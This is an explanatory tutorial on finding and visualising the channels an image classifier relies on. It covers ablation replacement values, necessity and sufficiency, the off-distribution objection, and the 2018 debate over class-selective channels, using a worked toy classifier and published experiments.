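# How to find and visualise the internal channels an image classifier relies on

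## Channels, activations and what it means to rely on them

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as zebra, bedroom or ambulance. A common kind is the convolutional neural network, which passes each picture through a series of layers. Most of these layers produce a stack of two-dimensional maps, called channels, and the last layer produces one score per class. A layer may have several hundred channels, and a given prediction may depend on only a few dozen of them. Researchers find those channels by changing their values and seeing how the scores change, and then generate images that show what the channels encode. They do this partly for practical reasons. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, points to medical diagnosis and autonomous driving as fields where the failures of such models have serious effects.

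### How a layer produces channels

A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small blocks of weights (numbers set during training). The network lays a filter over one spot of the layer's input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant. It repeats this with the same weights at every other spot, and the results form a grid. In many networks, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative number in the grid with zero. The finished grid is a channel (also called a "unit", "filter" or "feature map" in papers), and the numbers in it are its activations. A high activation at one place indicates that the input around that place matches the filter well.

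All the channels of one layer for one image, stacked together, form the activation tensor. Its three dimensions are channels, height and width.

GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going deeper with convolutions*, is one example. It won the 2014 ImageNet classification challenge, which had 1,000 classes. Newer networks have long since overtaken it, but much of the work on channels concerns networks of about this age and size. GoogLeNet consists largely of "Inception" modules, each of which runs several sets of filters side by side and joins their outputs. The inception4d module receives 512 channels of 14 by 14 activations and has four branches. The first applies 112 filters that each cover a single position, the second 288 filters of 3 by 3, and the third 64 filters of 5 by 5. The fourth takes local maxima and then applies 64 single-position filters. Together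 they produce 112 + 288 + 64 + 64 = 528 channels, again of 14 by 14.

The activation tensor at inception4d therefore holds 528 × 14 × 14 = 103,488 numbers, none of them negative, because a ReLU follows every filter. The input image is 224 × 224 pixels, so one step across a channel corresponds to 16 pixels. This is coarse, but enough to separate an animal's head from its legs in a close photograph. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls GoogLeNet's channel numbers relatively arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect each of the 528 channels to represent one visual concept.

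### Scores, probabilities and the split at a layer

GoogLeNet's last layer of weights produces 1,000 raw scores called logits, one per class. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

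Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and n is the number of classes. With two classes and logits of 10 and 8, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities, since only the differences count. The probability of "zebra" can therefore rise while its logit stays the same, if the other logits fall. Experimenters who want to know what supports "zebra", rather than what holds back "horse", often prefer the logit for this reason. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) uses the logit to measure the effect of channels.

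They also wrote the network as two functions, and the notation is useful. Choose a layer l. The front part, Φₗ, takes the image x and returns the activation tensor Φₗ(x). The rest of the network, Φₗ₊, takes that tensor and returns the score of a class. Running one after the other gives the full classifier:

Φ(x) = Φₗ₊(Φₗ(x))

For a cut at inception4d, the rest of the network comprises three more Inception modules, some pooling steps that shrink the grid and finally average over it, and the layer that yields the logits. No connection bypasses inception4d, so the picture can affect the score only through those 528 channels. This makes experiments possible. One can store the tensor, overwrite part of it, run only the rest of the network on the altered version and compare the logits. (In networks with shortcut connections the place of the cut needs more care, because information may travel around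 it.)

During training, GoogLeNet had a second, smaller classifier attached to inception4d, which predicted the same 1,000 classes. Szegedy and colleagues discarded it after training, so it plays no part in later predictions, however accurate it may have been.

### Responding, carrying information and being used

"This channel is a zebra channel" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

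It may mean that the channel *responds* to zebras, with high activations when a zebra is in the picture and low ones otherwise. To check this, one runs many images through the network and either looks at those with the highest activations or computes an index of class selectivity. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) averaged each channel's activations over its positions, then calculated the mean for the class that activates it most, μ₁, and the mean for all other classes, μ₂. Class selectivity is (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂), which is 1 for a channel active for only one class and 0 for a channel equally active for all classes.

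Or it may mean that the channel *carries information* about zebras, so that someone who knew its activations could guess better than chance whether a zebra is present. A strongly selective channel carries information, but a channel with moderate activations for many classes can carry more. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, lowered the class selectivity of channels but raised their mutual information with the class. Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

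Researchers usually test for information with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the activations. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, point out that a probe can fail even when the activations contain information about the property. In their example, a quantity M can be positive or negative, and the representation stores only its square. The representation then contains information about M, but no readout can recover the sign. A linear probe may also fail where a more flexible one would succeed, so a failed probe is evidence only about that family of probes.

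The last claim is that the model *uses* the channel, meaning that a change to the channel's activations would change the output. Only this claim describes reliance, and because it is causal, observing the network on ordinary images cannot settle it. Su and Zhang prove with a small construction that a representation can contain information the classifier doesn't use. The representation contains two independent numbers, M and Z, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A probe can read M perfectly, but changing M never changes the prediction.

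*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes networks with the older convolutional design AlexNet, trained to name one feature of a picture, such as its shape, while texture and colour varied independently of the right answer. Probes still recovered the irrelevant features from the trained networks at rates above chance. They recovered them even better from an untrained network, so a feature can be readable from the activations even if training did not put it there. The experiment does not show whether the trained networks used the irrelevant features at all.

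In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, then intervened on its tokens. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each. In the final layers, a linear probe recovered the count from the tokens of object patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing such a token with its counterpart from an image with a different count did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, yet the same replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2. The result shows that what a probe can decode may differ from what affects the prediction in a trained vision model. It is little evidence of how common this mismatch is elsewhere, because the experiment used tokens and synthetic images rather than channels and photographs.

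For channels, the most direct comparison again comes from Morcos and colleagues, who measured selectivity, mutual information and the effect of removal on the same networks. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, removing more selective channels tended to do *less* damage (a rank correlation of −0.428). Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. Mutual information predicted damage no better. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading, but others soon qualified this conclusion, as the bed unit below illustrates.

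*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance from causal role, because an intervention can establish that a component affects the behaviour while several accounts of what it computes remain possible. For example, a channel that the zebra score depends on might detect stripes, grassland, or something nobody has a word for.

### Necessary and sufficient

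Reliance has two basic forms, both defined using ablation, which means overwriting a channel's activations so that they no longer carry information about the image.

A channel is *necessary* for a prediction if ablating it alone changes the prediction. A set of channels is *sufficient* if ablating every other channel in the layer preserves the chosen output, meaning either that the top class stays the same or that a chosen logit stays at or above a set level.

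Whether a classifier relies on a channel depends partly on which images are tested. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed one channel that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Accuracy over all the test images fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23% on images of youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Each class has so little weight in the average that a large loss in one barely changes it. For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%, though no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%. Selectivity also predicted damage to individual classes well, which answers much of the worry that Morcos and colleagues had raised.

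Whether a channel is necessary also depends on how the output is measured. Suppose ablating a channel lowers the top logit from 9 to 7 while the runner-up stays at 6. The predicted class doesn't change, so the channel is not necessary for the prediction, but it is necessary for keeping the logit at its original value. The measure also affects which channels are sufficient, because keeping a class in first place may take fewer channels than keeping its full logit.

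One can remove a channel by replacing its activations with zeros or with their average over many images, and the rest of the network may respond differently to each. Morcos and colleagues found that averages did more damage than zeros on CIFAR-10. The choice matters even more when testing whether a small set of channels is sufficient, because the replacement values fill nearly the whole layer. With 25 of 528 channels kept, they fill the other 503.

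So a complete statement has the form "channel k is necessary for the top class, on these images, when zeros replace it". Papers often leave part of this out, and some use "necessary" and "sufficient" differently. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) applies the terms to parts of the input image, and *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) applies them to sets of pixels. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies channels, but it uses "sufficiency" to mean that amplifying the selected channels flips the prediction as intended. All the other channels keep working during that test, so a set that passes it might be unable to support the prediction alone.

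### From looking at filters to removing them

Early work studied what parts of a network respond to. Around 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus displayed the training images that most strongly activate a given filter, and Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman optimised images to make a chosen output as high as possible. Such pictures can make a recognisable channel seem important, and the two ablation studies of 2018, by Morcos and colleagues in March and Zhou and colleagues in June, tested whether such channels are. A year later Fong and colleagues combined the two lines of work. They used a mask with one number per channel to search for a small set of inception4d's channels that kept the class score high. They then passed the surviving activations to feature inversion, which looks for an image with matching activations. They said they were probably the first to use inversion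 to picture the difference between a layer's full activations and a perturbed version.

### A four-channel classifier

Real layers are too large to work through by hand, so a toy classifier will serve as the running example. Its layer has four channels, c1 to c4, each a single number instead of a grid. The rest of the network computes two logits:

zebra logit = 4 × min(1, c1 + c2) + c3 − 2 × c4

horse logit = 6 − 5 × c4

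min(1, c1 + c2) is the smaller of 1 and the sum of the first two channels. On one image, all four channels equal 1. The zebra logit is then 4 × 1 + 1 − 2 = 3 and the horse logit is 6 − 5 = 1, so the prediction is zebra. Channels c1 and c2 are duplicates because they have the same value and enter the formula in the same way. Channel c4 lowers the zebra logit by 2 and the horse logit by 5.

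## What replaces a channel when it is removed

An experimenter who removes a channel has to choose values to put in its place, because each filter in the next layer computes a weighted sum over all its incoming channels. Deleting the channel together with its weights is also such a choice, since it gives the same sum as filling the channel with zeros.

The choice of replacement value can change whether a channel counts as necessary for a prediction. In the toy classifier, c4 is 1 on the zebra image. Suppose its average over a dataset is 0.8. Replacing c4 with zero raises the zebra logit from 3 to 5 and the horse logit from 1 to 6, so the prediction changes to horse. Replacing it with 0.8 gives a zebra logit of 3.4 and a horse logit of 2, so the prediction stays zebra. Channel c4 is therefore necessary for the prediction when zero replaces it, but not when the mean does. The two logits are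 equal when c4 is 1/3, so only replacement values below 1/3 change the prediction to horse.

### The options

Let aₖ(x) be the activations of channel k on image x. The table lists the common replacement values and applies each to c4. In the example dataset, c4 is 1 on four out of five images and 0 on the fifth, and the other three channels are always 1.

| Method | Value for channel k | Example for c4 | Zebra and horse logits |
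|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 5 and 6 |
| Scaling by a mask | mₖ × aₖ(x), with mₖ from 0 to 1 | 0.5 (mₖ = 0.5) | 4 and 3.5 |
| Mean | average of aₖ(x′) over the images x′ of a dataset | 0.8 | 3.4 and 2 |
| Value from another image | aₖ(x′) for one other image x′ | 1 or 0 | 3 and 1, or 5 and 6 |
| Noise | aₖ(x) + ε, with ε random | 0.7 (ε = −0.3) | 3.6 and 2.5 |
| Optimal constant | a*, the constant with the lowest average loss | 0.71 | 3.6 and 2.4 |

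A mask value of 0 replaces the channel with zeros, and values between 0 and 1 weaken it. The mean can be a single number for the whole channel or a separate number for each position. When the replacement values come from other images, the result depends on which image is drawn, so experimenters usually repeat the test with many images and average the results. In the example, one draw in five changes the prediction. Morcos and colleagues scaled the noise to each channel's variance over the training set, so that channels with a small range received less noise.

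*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes total from partial ablation. In total ablation, the replacement value is independent of the image under study, which guarantees that the channel no longer carries information about that image. Zeros, means, optimal constants and values from a randomly drawn image all meet this condition. Partial ablation does not guarantee this. Adding noise or applying an intermediate mask value is partial because some of the original activation remains. Using a value from a counterfactual image is also partial, because the experimenter picks an image that resembles the original in everything except the feature of interest.

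### Where zero is an ordinary value

After a ReLU, the lowest value a channel can have is zero, which means that the input did not match the filter. Many channels are zero across most of the area of most images, so the later layers constantly received zeros from them during training.

But a ReLU channel may rarely be zero. c4 averages 0.8 in the dataset above, where it is sometimes 0, but it could have the same average in a dataset where it always lies between 0.7 and 0.9. In the second dataset, the later layers would never have received a zero from this channel. The distribution of c4's values shows which case applies.

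Batch normalisation adds a complication. Once training is over, it applies a fixed formula to each channel:

output = γ × (a − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation as estimated during training, and γ and β are learned constants. Suppose μ is −2, σ is 0.5, γ is 1 and β is 0.5. Ordinary outputs then lie around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. Setting the channel to zero before this step gives 1 × (0 + 2) / 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.5, which is four standard deviations above the usual level. The ReLU that follows leaves this positive value unchanged, so the channel is strongly active at every position instead of silent. Setting the channel to zero after the ReLU avoids this.

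The same mistake is possible when editing weights. Zhou and colleagues removed a channel by setting its filter's weights and bias to zero. In a plain AlexNet, this makes the channel zero for every image. If batch normalisation follows the filter, the experimenter must also set γ and β to zero, or the channel will take some other constant value.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) zeroes a channel's average after the final pooling step in ResNet50, a convolutional network with shortcut connections. The one remaining layer of weights computes each logit as a weighted sum of the channel averages plus a constant. Zeroing a channel therefore removes exactly that channel's term from each logit, and no later non-linear step can amplify the change before the logits. The effect of zeroing a channel at inception4d would pass through three more modules.

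### Zero or the mean

Researchers who ablate channels of image classifiers disagree about which constant should replace a channel's output. In *Neuron Shapley*, a method for scoring each filter's contribution to a network's performance, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) fixed a filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images. They argued that this stops information flowing through the filter while preserving the mean statistics of the signal, which zeros would not preserve.

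The argument holds only up to the next ReLU. A filter in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so replacing one input with its average leaves the average of the sum unchanged. The ReLU can still change the average of its output. Suppose a sum is +1 on half of the images and −1 on the other half, entirely because of one channel. The average after the ReLU is 0.5. With the channel fixed at its mean, the sum is always 0, and so is the ReLU's output. Mean replacement also removes the channel's variation and its correlation with other channels, and later layers may depend on both.

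Replacing a channel with its mean can even do harm on individual images. Suppose a channel is 10 on 5% of images and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.5. On 95% of images, replacing it with zero changes nothing, while replacing it with the mean adds a faint signal. If an experimenter ablates hundreds of such channels together, the faint signals may add up. This would explain why Morcos and colleagues, whose networks used ReLUs, found that replacing channels with their means did more damage than replacing them with zeros. They then used zeros in all their ablations, but didn't test this explanation.

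Zhang and McMillan also replaced removed channels with zeros. They ablated the channels that supported the original prediction and measured the ratio of the class score after ablation to the score before. They rejected the mean as a replacement because it can inject signals that resemble real features and sometimes gave ratios above 1.

A ratio above 1 could arise because the test used images in which a constant value had replaced a varying share of the pixels. When that share was large, a channel that detects, say, dog snouts might have been close to zero. Replacing its activation with the higher dataset mean would then make the "ablated" channel support the class more than the intact one did. The worry about injected signals is therefore sound for images with few original pixels left. It is weaker for a complete photograph of a dog, where the snout channel is probably well above its mean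 and mean replacement lowers it.

A ratio above 1 is inconvenient, but it doesn't show that zero is neutral. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that zeros can create unnatural internal states, and they didn't test replacing channels with values from other images. They found that zeroing the same number of randomly chosen channels barely changed the score. This is evidence against zeros doing general damage, though many of those channels may already have been close to zero.

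In the simplest case, the channel affects a logit only through one weight w, and replacing its activation a with r lowers the logit by w × (a − r). Using zero removes the channel's whole contribution, while using the mean removes only the part due to this image's difference from the average, so the two results differ by a fixed amount, w times the mean. For c4, the weights are −2 for zebra and −5 for horse, so zero raises the logits by 2 and 5, and the mean raises them by 0.4 and 1. The remaining four fifths of c4's contribution is the same as on an average image, so it doesn't distinguish this image from the average. The mean is therefore a reasonable choice for measuring the effect of what is specific to this image in c4's activation, and zero is the one to use for measuring what would happen if c4 were inactive.

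Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the various replacement values on one scale. Their experiments concern language models, but the arithmetic applies to any activation. Take two inputs from opposite classes, on which a component has the values a and a′. The midpoint is m = (a + a′) / 2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. A replacement value v then corresponds to a dose:

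λ = 2 × (m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the original value, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 inserts the value from the opposite class. If c4 is 1 on the zebra image and 0 on the horse image paired with it, the midpoint is 0.5 and Δ is −1. Replacing c4 with zero then has a dose of −1, so it gives the zebra image the horse image's value rather than only silencing the channel. Replacing c4 with its mean, 0.8, has a dose of 0.6 and leaves 60% of the contrast in place. If c4 were 0.6 on the horse image, the mean would have a dose of 0 and zero would have a dose of −4, far outside the range of −1 to 1 that the two images span.

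Neither zero nor the mean is always a neutral replacement. After a ReLU, zero is the better default for channels that output zero on most images, and the mean is better for channels that rarely do. The case for the mean is also stronger in sufficiency tests, where setting nearly the whole layer to zero may remove most of the usual input to the next layer's sums.

### A constant that does the least harm

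Instead of choosing between zero and the mean, one can search for the best constant. Li and Janson call this optimal ablation. Let p(x) be the model's original output on input x, and p(x; a) its output with the component fixed at a. The optimal constant is the one with the lowest average loss over a dataset:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(p(x; a), p(x))

L measures how much the output with the constant differs from the original output. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. No formula gives a* for a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

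The optimal constant for c4 in the toy classifier can be calculated by hand. With c4 at 1, the probability of zebra is about 0.88, and with c4 at 0 it is about 0.27. Since c4 is 1 on four images out of five, the average probability is about 0.76. A constant c4 gives every image the same probability, and the divergence is lowest when that probability equals the average. The zebra logit must then be 1.14 above the horse logit. This difference is 3 × c4 − 1, so c4 must be about 0.71. The optimal constant differs from the mean of 0.8 because the softmax is not linear. Li and Janson show that the mean is the optimal constant if the rest of the model is linear in the component and L is the squared distance.

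They begin their case for the method by distinguishing deletion from spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which may make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or may conflict with the other components in a way that never happened in training. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs and depends entirely on one component. If the component's information is removed, a sensible output is 50% for each class. If the component instead has its value from the other input, the model gives 100% to the wrong class.

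All total ablations delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the lowest achievable one to spoofing. Optimal ablation reaches this minimum by replacing the component with the constant that gives the lowest loss. A random replacement can't do better, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from constants and so can't be below the lowest of them. Li and Janson ablated single components of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on a task that required the right name at the end of a sentence. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss with zeros, 33.0% of the loss with the mean and 17.7% of the loss with values from random inputs. On their reading, spoofing accounted for about nine tenths of that component's apparent importance under zeros. The share could be quite different for channels in a convolutional network,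 particularly where zeros are common.

Optimal ablation can fail too, because some components may have no harmless value: every value they can take conveys something definite about the input. Li and Janson also acknowledge that the optimised constants may activate mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task. The result also depends on the dataset. If the dataset contains only zebra images on which c4 is 1, the optimal constant is 1, and "removing" c4 does nothing. Replacing a channel with its mean has the same problem, since an average over images of a single class can supply the evidence for that class that the experimenter meant to remove.

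### The off-distribution objection

A more general objection applies to every replacement value. It runs as follows:

1. Training adjusts the rest of the network only on activation tensors that training images produce.
2. Ablation usually creates a tensor that no such image would produce.
3. On such a tensor, training has not determined what the rest of the network does, so its output may depend on accidents such as the random initial weights.
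4. A change in the output may therefore reflect the strangeness of the tensor and not the loss of the channel's information.

Li and Janson go further than most critics in accepting that ablation creates unfamiliar tensors. They point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely, so nearly any change to one neuron produces a combination the model has never processed, even if the new value is ordinary in itself. But they argue that this doesn't always distort the result, because the replacement adds no error if the later computation treats the old and new values the same way. In the toy classifier, c1 and c2 are duplicates and might be equal on every real image. Setting c1 to 0 while c2 stays at 1 would then be unprecedented, but both logits stay the same because min(1, c1 + c2) is still 1.

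The claim about accidents of training comes from *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021), which is about removing words from text. In one of its examples, a model learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and the experimenter then removes a word by replacing it with a special mask symbol. The symbol never occurred in training, so the data cannot have taught the model what to predict for it. An importance score that compares the model's predictions for the word and the symbol therefore depends partly on an arbitrary prediction.

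Hase and colleagues also see a flaw in the usual form of the objection, which holds that one can't tell whether distribution shift or lost information lowered the score. They reply that, for a particular trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the prediction to change. They question how people interpret the importance score, which is taken to reflect what the model learned from data but may partly reflect a random seed. Likewise, ablation shows that this network's output changes when zeros replace channel k, but not that the size of the change measures the information in that channel.

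In vision, the best evidence that replacement values can mislead comes from experiments on pixels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs. They painted the patches black for a ResNet-50, and for a small vision transformer they dropped the corresponding tokens without replacing them. The ResNet's predictions drifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which suggests it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image removed they were largely unrelated to the picture. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class.

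They then tested eight replacement colours in LIME, a method that scores image regions by blanking them out. For the ResNet, the regions LIME ranked highest agreed across colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would, so the rankings depended mostly on the arbitrary choice of colour. We can't infer from this experiment how large the effect is for channels, because a zero after a ReLU is far more common in training than a black square.

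*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) still recommends dropping tokens for this reason, and presents the ability to do so as an advantage of transformers over convolutional networks. Channels can't be dropped in the same way. A token stands for a place in the image, and a transformer can process fewer places, but its weights still require every token to have the full list of numbers.

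### Replies and what they cost

One option is to use replacement values that could have occurred. A value from another image is sure to be possible for the channel alone, but not in combination with the other channels. To keep the combination plausible, one could draw a value that is likely given all the other channels. But if the other channels almost determine the value, this roughly restores the original activation, and the ablation removes almost nothing. Plausible replacements can also lower accuracy. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words, and averaging the predictions over plausible substitute words often lowered accuracy by over 10 percentage points more than the best method did.

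Comparing several replacement values takes less work. If a channel proves necessary whether it is replaced with zeros, means or values from other images, the result is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of one replacement. If the replacements give different results, as they do for c4, the differences should be reported. Agreement doesn't prove that the channel is necessary, because all of these tensors may differ from the network's normal activations in a similar way. Ablating the same number of random channels with similar activity helps estimate how much damage the replacement does by itself.

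Retraining deals with the objection most directly, by making ablated inputs or channels part of the training data. Ghorbani and Zou ruled out even brief retraining because their method evaluates too many sets of removed filters to retrain for each one. Hase and colleagues trained each model only once, adding to each batch a copy of every text with most of its words removed at random. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared. Jain and colleagues likewise found that a ResNet changed its predictions much less readily after training on images with half of their patches missing.

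However, the retrained network may rely on different channels from the original. Zhou and colleagues observed this when they trained an AlexNet with channel dropout, zeroing a random half of the channels in the fifth convolutional layer in each training batch so that zeros there became routine. Its accuracy was 2% lower than the ordinary network's. Removing a single channel from that layer did far less damage to any one class than in the ordinary network, because the information was spread over more channels. Removing one from the layer before it did more damage than in the ordinary network.

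## Necessary channels and what ablation shows

Once an experimenter has settled on a replacement value, testing single channels for necessity is a routine procedure. Zhou and colleagues carried it out on whole layers, in roughly these steps:

1. Run images that the network did not train on through the intact network, and record its accuracy overall and on each class.
2. Overwrite one channel at every position, for every image, and leave all the other channels alone.
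3. Run the same images again without retraining the network.
4. Subtract the new accuracies from the old ones.
5. Restore the channel and repeat with the next one.

This gives one number per class. Write A(c) for the intact network's accuracy on class c, and Aₖ(c) for its accuracy on that class without channel k. The class accuracy drop is

dₖ(c) = A(c) − Aₖ(c)

If every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the class drops. Zhou and colleagues used 200 images for each class of Places, a dataset of scene photographs, so one more or one fewer correct classification changes a class's accuracy by half a percentage point.

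A drop in accuracy can understate how many images a channel was necessary for, because removing the channel may also correct some wrong answers. Suppose that, among 200 images of a class, removing a channel turns five right answers into wrong ones and three wrong answers into right ones. The class accuracy drops by only one percentage point, although at least eight predictions changed. Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when the channel is necessary for quite a few individual images.

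### The dispute of 2018

Morcos and colleagues asked whether the channels most specialised in one class are also the ones a network most needs. They measured specialisation with the class selectivity index defined earlier. A channel with an average activation of 3 on zebras and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues tested a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In each network they set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the test loss rose. The loss rises as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to the rise in loss (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, as reported earlier. In the ResNet, too, removing selective channels did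 no more damage than removing others. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance. They also warned that activation maximisation, which produces an image that drives one unit as high as possible, might mislead people about how a network works.

Three months later, Zhou and colleagues replied with tests on AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet and Places. They confirmed the earlier result for overall accuracy. In the AlexNet trained on Places, removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. But when they looked at the class each removal hurt most, removing more selective channels did more damage. The bed channel was one example. Removing another channel, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs.

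Taking the worst of 365 classes makes the damage look larger, since some class will fare badly by chance. But Zhou and colleagues found that removing random mixtures of channels did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing single channels. The classes that suffered also matched what the channels responded to, which chance would not explain.

Selectivity is still only a fair guide to which class ablating a channel will harm most. Zhou and colleagues computed the selectivity index separately for every class and used it to predict each channel's worst-affected class in held-out networks. The predictions were right for only 38% of channels, though that is far above chance with 365 classes.

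### Why both findings hold

Averaging accuracy over classes explains most of the disagreement. A ReLU channel with a selectivity of exactly 1 is zero on every image outside one class, so replacing it with zero can only affect images of that class. Even if the network then misclassifies all of them, overall accuracy on 365 equally large classes falls by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. A less selective channel is active on many classes, so removing it can slightly reduce accuracy on each, which may add up to a larger overall drop. High selectivity therefore limits how much removing a channel can reduce overall accuracy, but the channel may still be important to one class.

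The bed channel fits this account. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 0.2 points, or about 73 points summed over the 365 classes (the published accuracies are rounded). Youth hostels lost 23 points and bedrooms lost 15, which together make up 38 of those points.

The account works less well for CIFAR-10. With only ten classes, removing a channel that one class needs might lower overall accuracy by as much as 10 points, which would be hard to miss. Removing the selective channels in that network probably did little damage for another reason, such as other channels carrying the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) mentions a 2018 experiment that points this way. Amjad and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units one at a time did little harm, but when they removed more and more units together, selectivity appeared to be beneficial.

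The effect of removing class-selective channels also depends on their depth in the network. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed channels from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, either starting with the most selective or in random order. Removing the selective channels first reduced accuracy less than random removal in the early and middle parts of the network, but more in the last part. They found that selectivity in the earlier parts rises sharply at the start of training and then recedes, and they regard the selective channels that remain there as leftovers. Since they measured only overall accuracy, some of those channels may still matter to a particular class.

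Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty for selectivity during training. This cut the average selectivity of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. So a network can learn the task without selective channels. But an AlexNet that has already learned to recognise bedrooms through a bed channel may depend on that channel even if a differently trained network would not have one, so the two results are compatible.

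### Removing channels in groups

If a class depends on several channels, removing them together should lower its accuracy more than removing any one. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a greedy search. They removed the channel whose loss lowered a class's accuracy most, then whichever remaining channel lowered it most next, and so on. In the fifth convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, class accuracy fell by about 28% on average after five removals and by more than 40% after ten. Removing the same number of random channels made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues appear to have chosen the channels and measured the drop in accuracy on the same images, which would exaggerate the effect somewhat.

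Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this by ranking channels on training images and measuring the damage from removing them on other images. They used VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, also trained on Places. They removed channels from the last convolutional layer, which has 512. For each class, they measured how well the network could tell that class from all the others, on a balanced test where guessing scores 50%.

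| Channels removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The balanced score understates the damage, because a network that never predicts "ski resort" still scores 50% by correctly labelling every other scene as not a ski resort. If false alarms are rare, a score of 81.4% means the network recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and a score of 53.5% means it recognises about 7%.

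The last two rows show that the classifier can hardly recognise a ski resort without the 20 channels, but does nearly as well with only those 20 as with the full layer. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced the score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered the full layer's score by only 3.6 points.

Bau and colleagues ranked the channels once, by how much damage removing each one alone did, so two duplicate channels could both have ranked low even if the class needed one of them. Removing the 492 lowest-ranked channels together partly guards against this, because the score would have dropped sharply if those channels had included such a pair.

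Some channels are important for more than one class. The channels that ranked in the top four for the most classes also best matched a nameable concept, as one would expect if a concept such as snow helps the classifier recognise several kinds of scene.

Experiments on newer networks have found the same pattern of concentrated damage. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used gradients to estimate how much each channel of a ResNet-50 raised or lowered the top logit on each of 50,000 images. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few recurring patterns, to find groups of channels that act together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely tied to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the others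 largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, eliminating a class took fewer removals when the groups were found from these estimated effects than when they were found from activations.

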